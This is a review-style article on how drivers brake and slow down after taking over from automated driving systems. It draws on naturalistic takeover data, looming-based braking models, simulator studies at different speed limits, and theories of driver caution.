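Research on emergencies in manual driving suggests that much of this braking would happen even without automation. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström, Lodin and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in everyday driving, involving cars, heavy trucks and buses. They argue that the time a driver takes to brake depends on how the vehicles are moving and how urgent the situation is, so it should not be treated as a fixed quantity.

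Drivers taking over from automation respond to time pressure in a similar way to manual drivers. Across the experiments that McDonald and colleagues pooled, drivers took about 0.27 seconds longer to respond for each extra second of time budget. In Markkula and colleagues' work, the increase was 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for manual drivers in rear-end emergencies. Both groups also brake more often when they have less time. Because of these similarities, McDonald and colleagues think existing models of manual braking could also describe takeovers.

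The main difference found between takeovers and manual driving is a delay. Holding a phone or a book, for example, can add as much as 1.6 seconds to the takeover time, because the driver has to put it down and find the wheel. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car gets 16 metres closer to the hazard in that time. The driver then has to brake harder, even if they respond to danger as they would in manual driving.

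The result of comparing takeovers with manual drives depends on when the two are matched. If researchers match them when the hazard appears, drivers who take over will probably brake harder, because they start later. To learn whether the takeover changes braking apart from this delay, researchers would need to match the speed, the gap and the closing speed when the driver starts to brake. McDonald and colleagues note that existing experiments have not separated the effects of delay from those of uncertainty about what to do.

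### Takeovers in everyday traffic

The largest set of real takeovers comes from Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They collected 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models with Level 2 automation, mostly in North America. In some clips, the car was driven by openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to their cars. In about two-thirds, the manufacturer's own system was driving and openpilot only recorded. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off.

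Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver had another reason to change speed, since these would have added a lot of slowing unrelated to automation. About 60% of the clips showed a turn, a lane change, or a stop for a traffic light or sign, with stops alone making up 19%. After a manual review, they kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another vehicle. In a blind check of 325 clips, the new labels matched the originals only 79% of the time.

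In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off, by a median of 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off. When drivers braked first, some of the braking recorded after the takeover was therefore probably the rest of the same pedal press, much as it was for the drivers in Munich who braked to switch off their cruise control.

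Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The share was 78.4% in the 994 cases where the car followed the same vehicle throughout. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

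This may sound as though drivers made things worse, but much of it follows from how time to collision works. If two vehicles keep their speeds, the time to collision falls by one second every second. When the driver brakes, it changes at a rate of

−1 + (gap × relative deceleration ÷ closing speed²)

where relative deceleration is how much harder the driver is braking than the vehicle ahead. The time to collision starts to rise only when relative deceleration exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. This is twice the minimum needed to avoid a collision. A driver who braked exactly as hard as necessary would therefore see the time to collision fall all the way.

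Braking also takes time to build up, and people tend to intervene when a gap is already closing. The 78.5% figure is good evidence that the danger often peaks after the driver takes over. It doesn't show that the automation would have handled the situation better, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had stayed on.

Most of these situations resolved quickly. Wang and Zhou estimate that within about 2.1 seconds, in half of the 2,031 cases, the car had stopped gaining on the vehicle ahead or the time to collision had returned to its level before the takeover. Across the reviewed takeovers, braking peaked shortly after the automation switched off and then declined, while accelerator use became more common. This looks like a short correction, but the clips end ten seconds after the takeover, so they can't rule out a small reduction in speed that lasts for minutes.

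Drivers also braked harder when the danger was greater. Peak deceleration rose with closing speed (rank correlation 0.61) and fell with time to collision (−0.50). It generally exceeded the minimum needed to avoid a collision, as in the simulator experiment by Roche and colleagues.

The hardest braking was reported in a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. The median peak deceleration in those cases was 3.3 m/s², and 17% exceeded 5 m/s². The researchers selected the clips partly for hard braking and low times to collision, so these figures are not typical of takeovers. In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it. Some of these drivers may have braked for a vehicle that the automation had not properly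 registered.

### Looming and the braking model

To describe how hard drivers braked, Wang and Zhou used looming, which measures how fast a car is closing on the vehicle ahead relative to the distance left:

looming = closing speed ÷ gap

While the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing, looming is one divided by the time to collision. A car closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle 30 metres away is six seconds from collision, so the looming is 0.17 per second. At half the distance, the same closing speed produces twice as much looming. The name comes from how the vehicle ahead appears to grow faster as it gets closer.

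Wang and Zhou fitted an equation for following another car, the Gazis-Herman-Rothery law of 1961, to 822 takeovers in which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds. When the gap is closing, their result is

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

with speed in metres per second, the gap in metres and braking in m/s². The number 3.21 sets the overall strength of the response. Braking is proportional to looming, so twice the looming means twice the braking at the same speed and gap. The 0.74 makes drivers brake harder at higher speeds, and the −0.22 makes them brake slightly harder at shorter gaps, even when looming is the same.

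The model uses the gap and looming from 0.34 seconds earlier. This delay also includes the time the car and its sensors take to respond, so it is not a reaction time. The full model also allows for the time the car needs to build up deceleration.

The table applies the equation to five invented situations and compares the result with the minimum deceleration that avoids a collision.

| Own speed | Gap | Closing speed | Looming | Predicted braking | Minimum needed |
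|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 30 m | 5 m/s | 0.17 per second | 2.3 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| 72 km/h | 30 m | 10 m/s | 0.33 per second | 4.6 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| 72 km/h | 15 m | 5 m/s | 0.33 per second | 5.4 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| 108 km/h | 30 m | 5 m/s | 0.17 per second | 3.1 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| 108 km/h | 45 m | 5 m/s | 0.11 per second | 1.9 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |

Doubling the closing speed doubles the predicted braking. Halving the gap more than doubles it, because looming doubles and the shorter gap adds another 16%. Raising the car's own speed from 72 to 108 km/h increases the braking by 35% if everything else stays the same.

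But drivers usually leave a longer gap at higher speeds. The faster car in the last row has the same 1.5-second headway as the car in the first row, and the model predicts less braking for it. The 0.74 therefore doesn't show that drivers brake more after takeovers on faster roads. Whether they do depends on the gaps they keep and how quickly they close on other vehicles.

In every row, the predicted braking is well above the minimum, which assumes steady braking that brings the cars to the same speed just as they touch. It makes sense that a driver who brakes firmly at first and eases off as the closing speed falls would exceed this minimum, and few drivers would want to leave so little margin. A peak above the minimum is therefore weak evidence of overreaction, and Roche and colleagues' comparison with the automation's own braking is more informative.

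The model fits reasonably well. When Wang and Zhou tested it on drivers left out of the fitting, its median error in predicting the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres if they supplied the actual movement of the vehicle ahead, and 1.84 metres if they had to predict that too. A rival formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, did about as well, so the fit doesn't prove that drivers judge danger by looming. The equation also assumes the proportional relationship.

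Looming may also help explain why drivers took over. Wang and Zhou used the model to simulate how a person would have driven during the previous second, and compared this with what the automated car had done. The odds that the automation would switch off in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for every 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded the simulated driver's. This fits the idea that people step in when the car brakes later or more gently than they would. But the extra looming improved predictions of takeovers only slightly over simpler measures of how fast the gap was closing.

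### Why the comparison needs manual driving

The braking model has no term for the takeover itself. If the car isn't gaining on anything, looming is zero and the model predicts no braking at any speed, so it can't account for a driver who slows down on an empty road after taking over. The model's success with car-following shows that hazards explain a good deal of the braking when there is a vehicle ahead, but not whether drivers also slow down when there isn't.

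Researchers could test whether a takeover adds to the braking by comparing these takeovers with manual drives matched at the moment the driver starts to brake. They could test for general slowing with matched drives that have no vehicle ahead.

Wang and Zhou did not make this comparison. They fitted their model only to driving just after a takeover, then used it as the standard for how a person would normally drive. If taking over makes people brake harder than usual, the model already includes that extra braking and can't be used to detect it.

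## Does the slowing grow with the speed limit?

No published experiment appears to show that drivers slow down more after a takeover on faster roads. To show this, researchers would have to compare speed after a takeover with a manual baseline at two or more speed limits. A group in Queensland has run such an experiment but has published only two example drives. Other researchers have compared takeovers at different speeds without a manual baseline, and their results are inconsistent. Drivers have a reason, based on physics, to take more kilometres per hour off a high speed than a low one, but they have less reason to take off a larger share of their speed.

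### The closest thing to a direct test

Whether slowing grows with speed matters more now that the rules allow Level 3 cars to drive fast. UN Regulation 157 originally limited lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues explain in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes by themselves while coming to a safe stop. If slowing grows with speed, experiments in slow traffic will underestimate it at 130 km/h.

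An experiment with eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority can't show whether the slowing after a takeover grows with the speed limit, because the assessors couldn't slow the car. They sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a wall with a screen that showed the road ahead, and had a steering wheel and pedals that controlled nothing. They could take over by pressing two buttons and could say what they were thinking, but a hidden driver in the front did all the driving, even after each takeover. The simulated system was also available only in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so there was no faster road to compare.

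The assessors' comments suggest that people sometimes take over a slow car to go faster. The assessors took over 43 times without a takeover request. The hidden driver had instructions to stay at or below 60 km/h during automated driving, even when the surrounding traffic was faster, and several assessors took over to keep up with the traffic. One spoke of changing lanes "to get back up to the speed limit". The Munich drivers who pressed the accelerator to override their cruise control did something similar.

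*Impact of drivers' take-over manoeuvres on automated vehicles' traffic flow dynamics* (Mohammadian, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the Queensland experiment. Participants in a driving simulator spent about 25 minutes on two connected four-lane motorways, which had the same layout and traffic but different speed limits. They drove the route under three conditions: manually throughout, with Level 4 automation driving part of the way while they solved riddles on paper, and with Level 3 automation driving that same part while they watched the road.

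On each motorway, participants first drove through stop-and-go traffic and then travelled at a steady speed for about ten minutes, with or without automation. They then approached a stationary vehicle, which began to move. The two vehicles in front of them slowed down, and in the automated conditions the car issued a takeover request. Mohammadian and colleagues therefore recorded manual driving and takeovers on both a slower and a faster motorway, which provides the data needed to test whether the slowing grows with the speed limit.

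The researchers have published only two example drives, both from the condition with riddles. In one, the driver took a long time to take over and then reacted so sharply that the automated vehicle behind had to stop. In the other, the driver took over sooner and disturbed the following traffic much less. The examples illustrate how a takeover affects the vehicles behind, which is the researchers' main interest, but they don't show the effect of the speed limit. No results for the two limits seem to have appeared since.

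Even full results would need careful reading, because the stationary vehicle was the same distance away on both motorways. To illustrate with invented numbers, a car would cover 150 metres in 6.8 seconds at 80 km/h but in 4.9 seconds at 110 km/h. Comparing each takeover with the manual drive on the same motorway would remove much of this difference in urgency, but not all of it, because a driver who responds one second late loses 22 metres at 80 km/h and 31 metres at 110 km/h. Drivers might then brake harder on the faster motorway because they had lost more distance.

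### City streets and highways

*Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared takeovers at 35 mph (56 km/h) in a simulated city with those at 60 mph (97 km/h) on a simulated highway. The 40 participants, all university students, did a memory task on a tablet until the car issued a takeover request and simultaneously switched off the automation. Some then had to change lanes to avoid a hazard, such as a stranded vehicle or roadworks, while others had to follow a curve.

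Du and colleagues measured the peak resulting acceleration, which combines braking, speeding up and cornering in one figure.

| Situation | City, 56 km/h | Highway, 97 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ahead | 3.44 m/s² | 6.56 m/s² |
| Curve | 3.79 m/s² | 2.70 m/s² |

The peak was nearly twice as high on the highway when there was a hazard ahead (p < 0.001) but 29% lower there when there was a curve (p = 0.006), so faster roads didn't consistently lead to harsher driving.

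Drivers who faced a hazard had 6.39 seconds to avoid it in the city but only 3.73 seconds on the highway, because the car always issued the takeover request 100 metres before the hazard. They began to steer or brake after 2.05 seconds in the city and 1.78 seconds on the highway. If the car held its speed until then, it would have been 68 metres from the hazard in the city and 52 metres from it on the highway. Stopping within those distances would take a deceleration of 1.8 m/s² in the city and 6.9 m/s² on the highway. Drivers could change lanes instead, but they also had less time to do that on the highway. Four of the five crashes happened on the highway.

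Short notice is enough to make takeovers worse, as Du, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time*, found when they varied it directly. The harsher driving on the highway may therefore be an effect of the time budget. Giving drivers the same time on both roads would reduce this problem but wouldn't solve it, because the braking needed to stop still depends on speed:

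deceleration needed to stop = speed ÷ (2 × time left when braking starts)

If drivers had 6.39 seconds' notice on the highway and the same response time, they would need to brake at 2.9 m/s² to stop. That is much less than 6.9 m/s², but about 60% more than in the city.

The curves also differed, with a radius of 600 metres and a 3.4-metre shoulder on the highway, and a radius of 300 metres and no shoulder in the city. Du and colleagues think drivers were smoother on the highway because the car had to turn less sharply. At the speed limit, it would turn about 2.6 degrees per second on the highway and 3.0 in the city.

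That difference is small, and following the curve required more sideways acceleration (speed squared divided by radius) on the highway, about 1.2 m/s² compared with 0.8 m/s² in the city. The higher peaks in the city must therefore come largely from how drivers steered and used the pedals. Steering is the more likely source, since the steering angle varied about five times as much on the city curves. Drivers there had no shoulder beside them, so they may have corrected small errors more urgently.

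Du and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by S. Li and others, in which resulting accelerations were smaller on city roads than on highways. This agrees with Du and colleagues' result for hazards but not with their result for curves. The same five researchers and two others had already studied takeover readiness and performance at different speeds in a two-page conference paper, *Examining effects of scenario type and vehicle speed on takeover readiness* (Kim, Robert and colleagues, 2020).

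Response times don't answer the question either. *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 drivers on simulated highways and urban roads while they listened to music, watched videos or summarised the news. Drivers took longer to respond on urban roads. The average difference was 0.68 times its standard deviation across drivers, a fairly large effect, but only 12 drivers had valid data. In Du and colleagues' experiment, drivers responded sooner in the city when they had to follow a curve, and about equally fast on both roads when there was a hazard.

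Liu and colleagues also interviewed 17 of their participants, who generally found urban roads more complex despite the lower speeds, but thought a mistake on a highway could have worse consequences. Either view could lead a driver to slow down after a takeover, so it isn't obvious on which road drivers would slow down more. We can't tell from this study, because it measured neither speed nor braking.

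An experiment's design can also create a difference between fast and slow roads unintentionally. In the British simulator study *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, the faster takeover happened at 68 mph (109 km/h) before roadworks, where the researchers expected drivers to slow down in response to speed limit signs. The slower takeover happened at 37 mph (60 km/h) as congestion cleared, when they expected drivers to accelerate to match the traffic. Comparing the change in speed between the two would probably show more slowing at the higher speed, even if taking over had no effect.

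### Takeovers at 60, 80 and 100 km/h

In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fifteen drivers took over a simulated car at 60, 80 or 100 km/h in the same kind of emergency and steered around an obstacle. The researchers recorded their eye movements and arm muscle activity.

After the takeover request, drivers looked around, checked their mirrors and then fixed their gaze on the road ahead. This took longer at higher speeds and less time when they had shorter notice. The extra time matters because a faster car also travels farther each second. In three seconds, a car travels 50 metres at 60 km/h and 83 metres at 100 km/h.

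Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far ahead drivers looked once they had settled, measured as the time the car would take to reach the point they were looking at. This was about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, 1.7 to 1.9 seconds at 80 km/h and 1.85 to 2.1 seconds at 100 km/h, or roughly 22 to 27 metres at 60 km/h and 51 to 58 metres at 100 km/h. Just after the takeover, drivers looked at a point closer to the car than they did once settled, and the difference was larger at higher speeds.

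Speed had no clear effect on how long drivers took to regain steady control with their arms. The time depended on experience. Skilled drivers took about 6 to 7 seconds and novices took 9 to 11.

These results give one reason to expect more slowing at higher speeds. If drivers keep their foot off the accelerator while they look around, they will lose speed for longer on a fast road. But Zhang and colleagues analysed steering, gaze and muscle activity, not how much drivers slowed compared with manual driving. Their sample of fifteen people, split into three experience groups, is also small for comparing three speeds.

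The speed term in the braking model from Wang and Zhou can't show growth either, because they had no manual baseline.

### What stopping distance predicts

The best argument for growth comes from the distance a car needs to stop. It first travels at full speed while the driver responds, and then covers more ground while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, t is the response time in seconds and a is the deceleration in m/s². The distance covered during the response is proportional to speed. The braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

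The table shows how much driving 5% slower shortens the stopping distance, assuming a response time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Stopping distance | 5% cut in speed | Distance saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 34.6 m | 2.5 km/h | 2.4 m |
| 80 km/h | 68.6 m | 4.0 km/h | 5.1 m |
| 100 km/h | 96.8 m | 5.0 km/h | 7.5 m |
| 130 km/h | 147.3 m | 6.5 km/h | 11.8 m |

The same 5% cut saves about five times as much distance at 130 km/h as at 50 km/h. This is partly because 5% of a higher speed is a larger cut, and partly because each km/h cut saves more distance at higher speeds. A cut of 5 km/h saves 4.7 metres at 50 km/h and 9.1 metres at 130 km/h.

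Drivers might slow down more on faster roads because they gain more by it, but they might also slow down less. A driver who wants only five extra metres has to slow down by 5.3 km/h at 50 km/h, but by just 2.7 km/h at 130 km/h.

A driver might instead slow down to make up for a slower response. Suppose someone who has just been reading needs 2 seconds to respond to a hazard instead of 1.5. To keep the same stopping distance, they would have to slow from 50 to 43.5 km/h, or from 130 to 120.7 km/h. The reduction on the faster road is larger in km/h (9.3 compared with 6.5) but smaller as a share of speed (7% compared with 13%).

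Drivers may plausibly slow more where the speed limit is higher, because stopping distance increases with speed, but the pattern this predicts depends on what they are trying to achieve. They are also unlikely to calculate stopping distances while driving.

### Kilometres per hour or per cent

Whether the slowing grows can depend on the unit. The table compares the examples above with a driver who always slows by 4 km/h.

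| What the driver does | Slowing at 50 km/h | Slowing at 130 km/h | Change in km/h | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows by 5% | 2.5 km/h (5%) | 6.5 km/h (5%) | Grows | Stays the same |
| Makes up for a response half a second slower | 6.5 km/h (13%) | 9.3 km/h (7%) | Grows | Shrinks |
| Slows by 4 km/h | 4 km/h (8%) | 4 km/h (3%) | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| Gains five metres | 5.3 km/h (11%) | 2.7 km/h (2%) | Shrinks | Shrinks |

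In the first row, the effect more than doubles between the two roads when reported in kilometres per hour, but does not grow when reported as a percentage. Both results are correct, because one describes the absolute effect and the other the relative effect.

Measuring the slowing in kilometres per hour is more useful for working out how a takeover disturbs other traffic, because a following driver has to deal with the actual difference in speed. To show that drivers become disproportionately careful as the limit rises, researchers would have to find that the slowing grows as a percentage of speed, since a driver who always slows by the same percentage loses more kilometres per hour at a higher speed.

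### What else changes with the speed limit

Even a driver who presses neither pedal loses more speed on a fast road than on a slow one, because air resistance rises with the square of speed. With typical air and rolling resistance and no engine braking, a 1,500 kg car that coasts for four seconds loses about 2 km/h at 50 km/h and about 6 km/h at 130 km/h, which is 4% to 5% of its speed in both cases.

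Coasting could therefore produce almost the same figures as a deliberate 5% cut. Four seconds of coasting is realistic, since the typical driver in the Delft simulator took about that long to press the accelerator. Comparing the results with manual driving wouldn't remove this effect, because manual drivers already have a foot on the pedal. Researchers would need to record accelerator position and look separately at the speed drivers choose after they first press it.

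The automation's speed could also make the slowing appear to grow with the limit. A driver might normally do 52 km/h where the limit is 50, and 121 km/h where it is 130. If the automation drives exactly at the limit, a driver who returns to their usual speed after a takeover will speed up by 2 km/h on the slow road and slow down by 9 km/h on the fast one. The slowing then seems to grow with the limit when measured against the automation's speed, even though the driver is no slower than in their normal manual driving on either road.

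Roads with high limits also usually have gentler curves, wider lanes and fewer junctions, and they often have no pedestrians. A driver who has been reading may need longer to make sense of a busy street than an empty motorway, and so may slow down more in town. This could hide a tendency to slow down more at higher speeds, because a comparison between a city street and a motorway shows only the combined effect of speed and road type.

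Drivers on slow roads also have less room to slow down. A car that slows by 15 km/h from 130 km/h is still moving faster than most lorries, but the same reduction from 30 km/h halves its speed and will probably annoy the driver behind. Drivers in town may also already be going slowly because of parked cars or a crossing ahead. They could therefore be just as worried after a takeover as drivers on a motorway and still slow down less.

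Traffic has a similar effect, because a driver stuck behind a lorry is already going slowly and can't slow down much more. If one road in an experiment is busier than the other, taking over will seem to slow drivers less on that road, whatever the speed limit.

### An experiment that would settle it

In a simulator, researchers can change the speed limit while keeping the rest of the road the same. They could use one straight dual carriageway, with light traffic and no vehicle close ahead, and put up signs for 50, 80, 110 or 130 km/h. Each participant would drive at every limit, both manually and after a takeover, in random order. The takeovers would have to be non-critical, since a hazard at a fixed distance becomes more urgent as speed rises.

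The automation should drive at the speed each participant normally chooses at that limit, which the researchers could measure in an earlier session. Otherwise some drivers would speed up or slow down after the takeover just to return to their usual speed. The researchers would record both pedals for several minutes to distinguish a few seconds of coasting from a lower chosen speed.

One drawback is that a 50 km/h sign looks odd on a wide, empty road, so some participants might ignore it. Researchers could detect this from the manual baseline, but the participants' behaviour might not generalise well to real streets. They could add a second road that looks like a street on the edge of a town, and use limits of 50 and 80 km/h on both roads. An effect of the limit would appear as a difference in slowing between 50 and 80 km/h on each road, and an effect of the kind of road as a difference between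 the two roads at the same limit.

The key statistical result would be the interaction between taking over and the speed limit. An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another. With two limits, the simplest model is

speed = b₀ + b₁ × takeover + b₂ × fast + b₃ × takeover × fast

Here "takeover" is 1 after a takeover and 0 in manual driving, and "fast" is 1 at the higher limit and 0 at the lower one. The number b₁ is the effect of taking over at the lower limit, and b₃ is how much that effect changes at the higher limit. If taking over slows drivers down, a negative b₃ means it slows them more at the higher limit.

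Suppose drivers average 50 and 130 km/h in the manual drives, and 47.5 and 123.5 km/h after a takeover. Then b₁ is −2.5 km/h and b₃ is −4 km/h, so the slowing grows from 2.5 to 6.5 km/h. If the researchers model the logarithm of speed, the coefficients measure proportional changes. Drivers slow by 5% at both limits, so b₃ becomes zero. Reporting both versions would show whether drivers slowed by a larger share of their speed or only by more kilometres per hour. Testing more than two limits would show whether the effect rises steadily or jumps at a particular speed.

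To find out whether slowing differs between a fast road and a slow one, researchers would have to test the difference directly. A significant result on only the fast road isn't enough, because if drivers slowed by 5% on both, an experiment could easily detect the 6.5 km/h drop on the fast road and miss the 2.5 km/h drop on the slow one.

Testing whether the slowing grows with the speed limit takes more drivers than testing for slowing on a single road, because it compares four measurements per driver instead of two, and each adds random variation. Suppose each driver's average speed in each condition varies at random with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. At the usual 5% significance level, about a dozen drivers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6.5 km/h reduction on the fast road. About 50 would be needed for the same chance of detecting a 4 km/h difference in slowing between the two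 roads. An experiment with 29 drivers, as many as in the Leeds overtaking study, would fail to detect that difference nearly half the time.

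## Is it caution, or something else?

Drivers may slow down after a takeover out of caution, but no published experiment seems to have shown this. Researchers who mention caution mostly infer it from the slower driving, without measuring how risky the situation felt or whether the driver was still looking around. Speed can also drop because the automation had been driving faster than the driver likes, or because the driver is slow to press the accelerator. It may also matter which control the driver uses to take over, whether the car feels unfamiliar, and whether the driver expects trouble because it is an experiment. Some of these explanations have better evidence than caution for the first few seconds after a takeover.

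### Slowing down to gain time

Drivers may slow down after a takeover out of caution, because they have missed what was happening on the road during automated driving. Someone who looks up from a book doesn't know how close the lorry in front is or whether there is a car in the next lane. Slowing down gives them more time to find out and decide what to do.

The Dutch driving assessors in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' think-aloud study described this kind of uncertainty. When they got a takeover request, they checked their mirrors and looked for the reason. One wanted to know whether there was "someone on my bumper" in case they had to brake suddenly. Another, surprised by a request when little was going on, wondered whether they had missed something. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite an on-road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as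 they do in manual driving.

Ray Fuller's task-capability model, described in *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023), is one of several psychological theories of how drivers choose their speed. In this model, the difficulty of driving depends on the demands of the task and the driver's capability at that moment. Speed, traffic and bad weather raise the demands, while experience, emotions and eyesight affect capability. As the demands approach the limit of what drivers can manage, driving feels harder and riskier. They can then slow down, which lowers the demands, or pay closer attention, which raises their capability.

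In Fuller's model, a takeover leaves the driver less capable for a while. The model predicts more slowing in heavy traffic or rain, and after an absorbing task. Speed should recover as the driver catches up with what is happening. But a driver who takes over on an easy road may have capability to spare, and one who concentrates harder may not need to slow down.

In 1982, Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed a different theory, called risk homeostasis. In this theory, people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour when the risk they perceive is above or below it. If the theory is right, drivers would slow down after a takeover only if it made driving feel riskier than usual. If automation had left them feeling safer, they would drive faster or follow more closely.

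Fuller's and Wilde's theories often predict the same behaviour, but researchers could test them against each other by changing the consequences of a mistake without making the driving harder. Suppose drivers take over on two roads that are identical except that one runs beside a field and the other beside a steep drop. Wilde's theory predicts more slowing beside the drop, while Fuller's predicts about the same slowing on both roads, provided the drop doesn't distract the driver.

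Delmas and colleagues also describe Heikki Summala's comfort-zone model, in which drivers try to keep a safe distance from other vehicles and obstacles. They also want to travel smoothly, follow rules and social norms, and make progress, so slowing down can feel like a penalty. This suggests that drivers will slow down when a gap feels too small and speed up again soon after, and that they have little reason to slow down on an empty road.

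All three theories can explain almost any result if researchers don't measure the driver's state separately. Researchers can say that drivers who slowed down felt less capable or more at risk, and that those who didn't slow down felt fine.

Slowing down also gains a driver little time. A driver 100 metres from a junction reaches it in 3.6 seconds at 100 km/h and in 4 seconds at 90 km/h. The same reduction is more useful behind a car that keeps its speed, because it widens the gap by nearly 3 metres every second. Drivers can also leave the automation on for longer when nothing is urgent. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-critical takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some careful drivers may do most of their looking before they take over, and then drive at their normal speed.

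Some evidence is consistent with drivers braking out of caution. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2015 experiment by Louw and others in which drivers could take over with the brake, the steering wheel or a button. In heavy fog, drivers mostly used the brake, even when the vehicle ahead was only changing lanes normally. In light fog, they mostly used the steering wheel for the same event, and the brake least often. Fuller's model predicts this, since a driver who can't see far gains more from slowing down. But people also slow down in fog when driving manually, so the result doesn't show that the takeover made them careful.

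In the experiment by Pampel and colleagues, drivers leaving a simulated traffic jam were slower after 5 seconds' notice than after 50, which is also consistent with caution. But if drivers slow down because they have lost track of the traffic, they should slow down more after playing a game, and playing Tetris beforehand made no measurable difference to their speed. In the car-following experiment by Louw and colleagues, drivers even left shorter gaps after automation than before it, and again it made little difference whether they had been watching the road or a screen.

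### Returning to a preferred speed

A driver who takes over a car travelling faster than they like will slow down even if they feel completely in control. Evidence for this comes from a simulator study by Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2024), *Personalizing automated driving speed to enhance user experience and performance*. The researchers recorded the speeds at which 52 people chose to drive. An automated car then drove each of them along a motorway twice, once at their chosen speed and once 20 km/h faster. Sometimes a stationary vehicle blocked the lane and they had to take over.

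Drivers used the brake less and pressed it more gently when the car had been travelling at their own speed. Their maximum deceleration was lower and their speed varied less. They also found the automated drive more comfortable at that speed because it felt safer.

The stationary vehicle ahead weakens these results as evidence that drivers were returning to their preferred speed, because a faster car needs harder braking whatever its driver prefers. For a driver whose preferred speed is 110 km/h, the faster car travels at 130 km/h. It needs about 40% more deceleration to stop than a car at 110 km/h if both start braking at the same distance from the obstacle, and 18% more if both start with the same time left before reaching it.

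The result doesn't count against caution either. A careful driver, a driver with a preferred speed and a driver who has to stop in time would all brake harder in the faster car. *Ma voiture automatisée devrait-elle conduire comme moi ?* (Delmas, 2023) used Fuller's model to predict that people would take over better at their own speed, because the task would match their capability. Delmas didn't let participants do other tasks during the automated drive, so they had less reason to lose track of the traffic than someone reading a book.

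A test with no hazard ahead at the takeover would separate these explanations. Before handing over, the automation could drive 20 km/h below each person's usual speed, at that speed, or 20 km/h above it. If drivers only return to their usual speed, someone who normally drives at 110 km/h should end up at 110 km/h in all three cases. If that person is being cautious, they should settle at a lower speed, perhaps 105 km/h, even when the automation had been driving at 110 km/h.

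In a 2023 study, Delmas and colleagues asked 103 people online how fast they would drive in written scenarios, and how fast they would want a Level 3 car to drive. On average, people wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would. Those with the most trust in automated cars wanted almost exactly their own speed. If drivers can set the car's speed, even a careful driver who distrusts the automation may therefore choose a low speed and then speed up after taking over. This is one more reason not to judge caution by comparing a driver's speed with the automation's.

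### Pedals, a button or the steering wheel

Karimi, Barbin and colleagues compared taking control with the pedals, a button and the steering wheel. In a simulator, 30 Norwegian drivers each drove a motorway route with a 110 km/h limit three times, using a different control each time. They had five seconds' notice before each takeover. They had to take over to leave the motorway and again to rejoin it from a ramp. On the last drive, they also came upon two crashed vehicles on a bend, where they could see only 150 metres ahead. Ten drivers used each control in this emergency.

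A companion paper, *Impact of take-over control mechanisms on merging operations of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Hazoor and colleagues, 2025), analysed how the same drivers joined the motorway. The table combines the averages from both papers.

| Control | Takeover time when merging | Speed when merging | Takeover time before the crash | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
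| Pedals | 1.40 s | 78.6 km/h | 1.04 s | 3.07 s |
| Button | 1.69 s | 77.7 km/h | 2.49 s | 1.35 s |
| Steering wheel | 2.38 s | 76.7 km/h | 2.00 s | 1.81 s |

In the emergency, drivers using the pedals took over soonest and stayed furthest from a collision. Three drivers hit the crashed vehicles after using the button, and one after using the steering wheel. These differences could arise even if the drivers were equally cautious, because pressing the brake takes control and slows the car in one movement, while a driver who presses a button still has to find the brake.

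The merging speeds are more relevant to caution, because there was no hazard and no through traffic on the motorway. Drivers merged about 1.9 km/h slower after taking over with the steering wheel than with the pedals. Karimi and colleagues suggest that steering required more thought, so drivers slowed down to give themselves time and merge more safely, but they did not measure mental effort.

A simpler explanation is that drivers who used the wheel took over one second later than those who used the pedals, and so had a second less to speed up. The automation brought the car along the ramp at 70 km/h. If it held that speed until the takeover and the driver then accelerated steadily, reaching the average merging speed of drivers who used the pedals would take an acceleration of just under 0.4 m/s². At that rate, starting a second later would lower the merging speed by about 1.3 km/h, roughly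 two-thirds of the difference between wheel and pedals. The remaining difference is small, and drivers who used the wheel also cornered more sharply as they changed lanes, which is hard to reconcile with a more careful merge.

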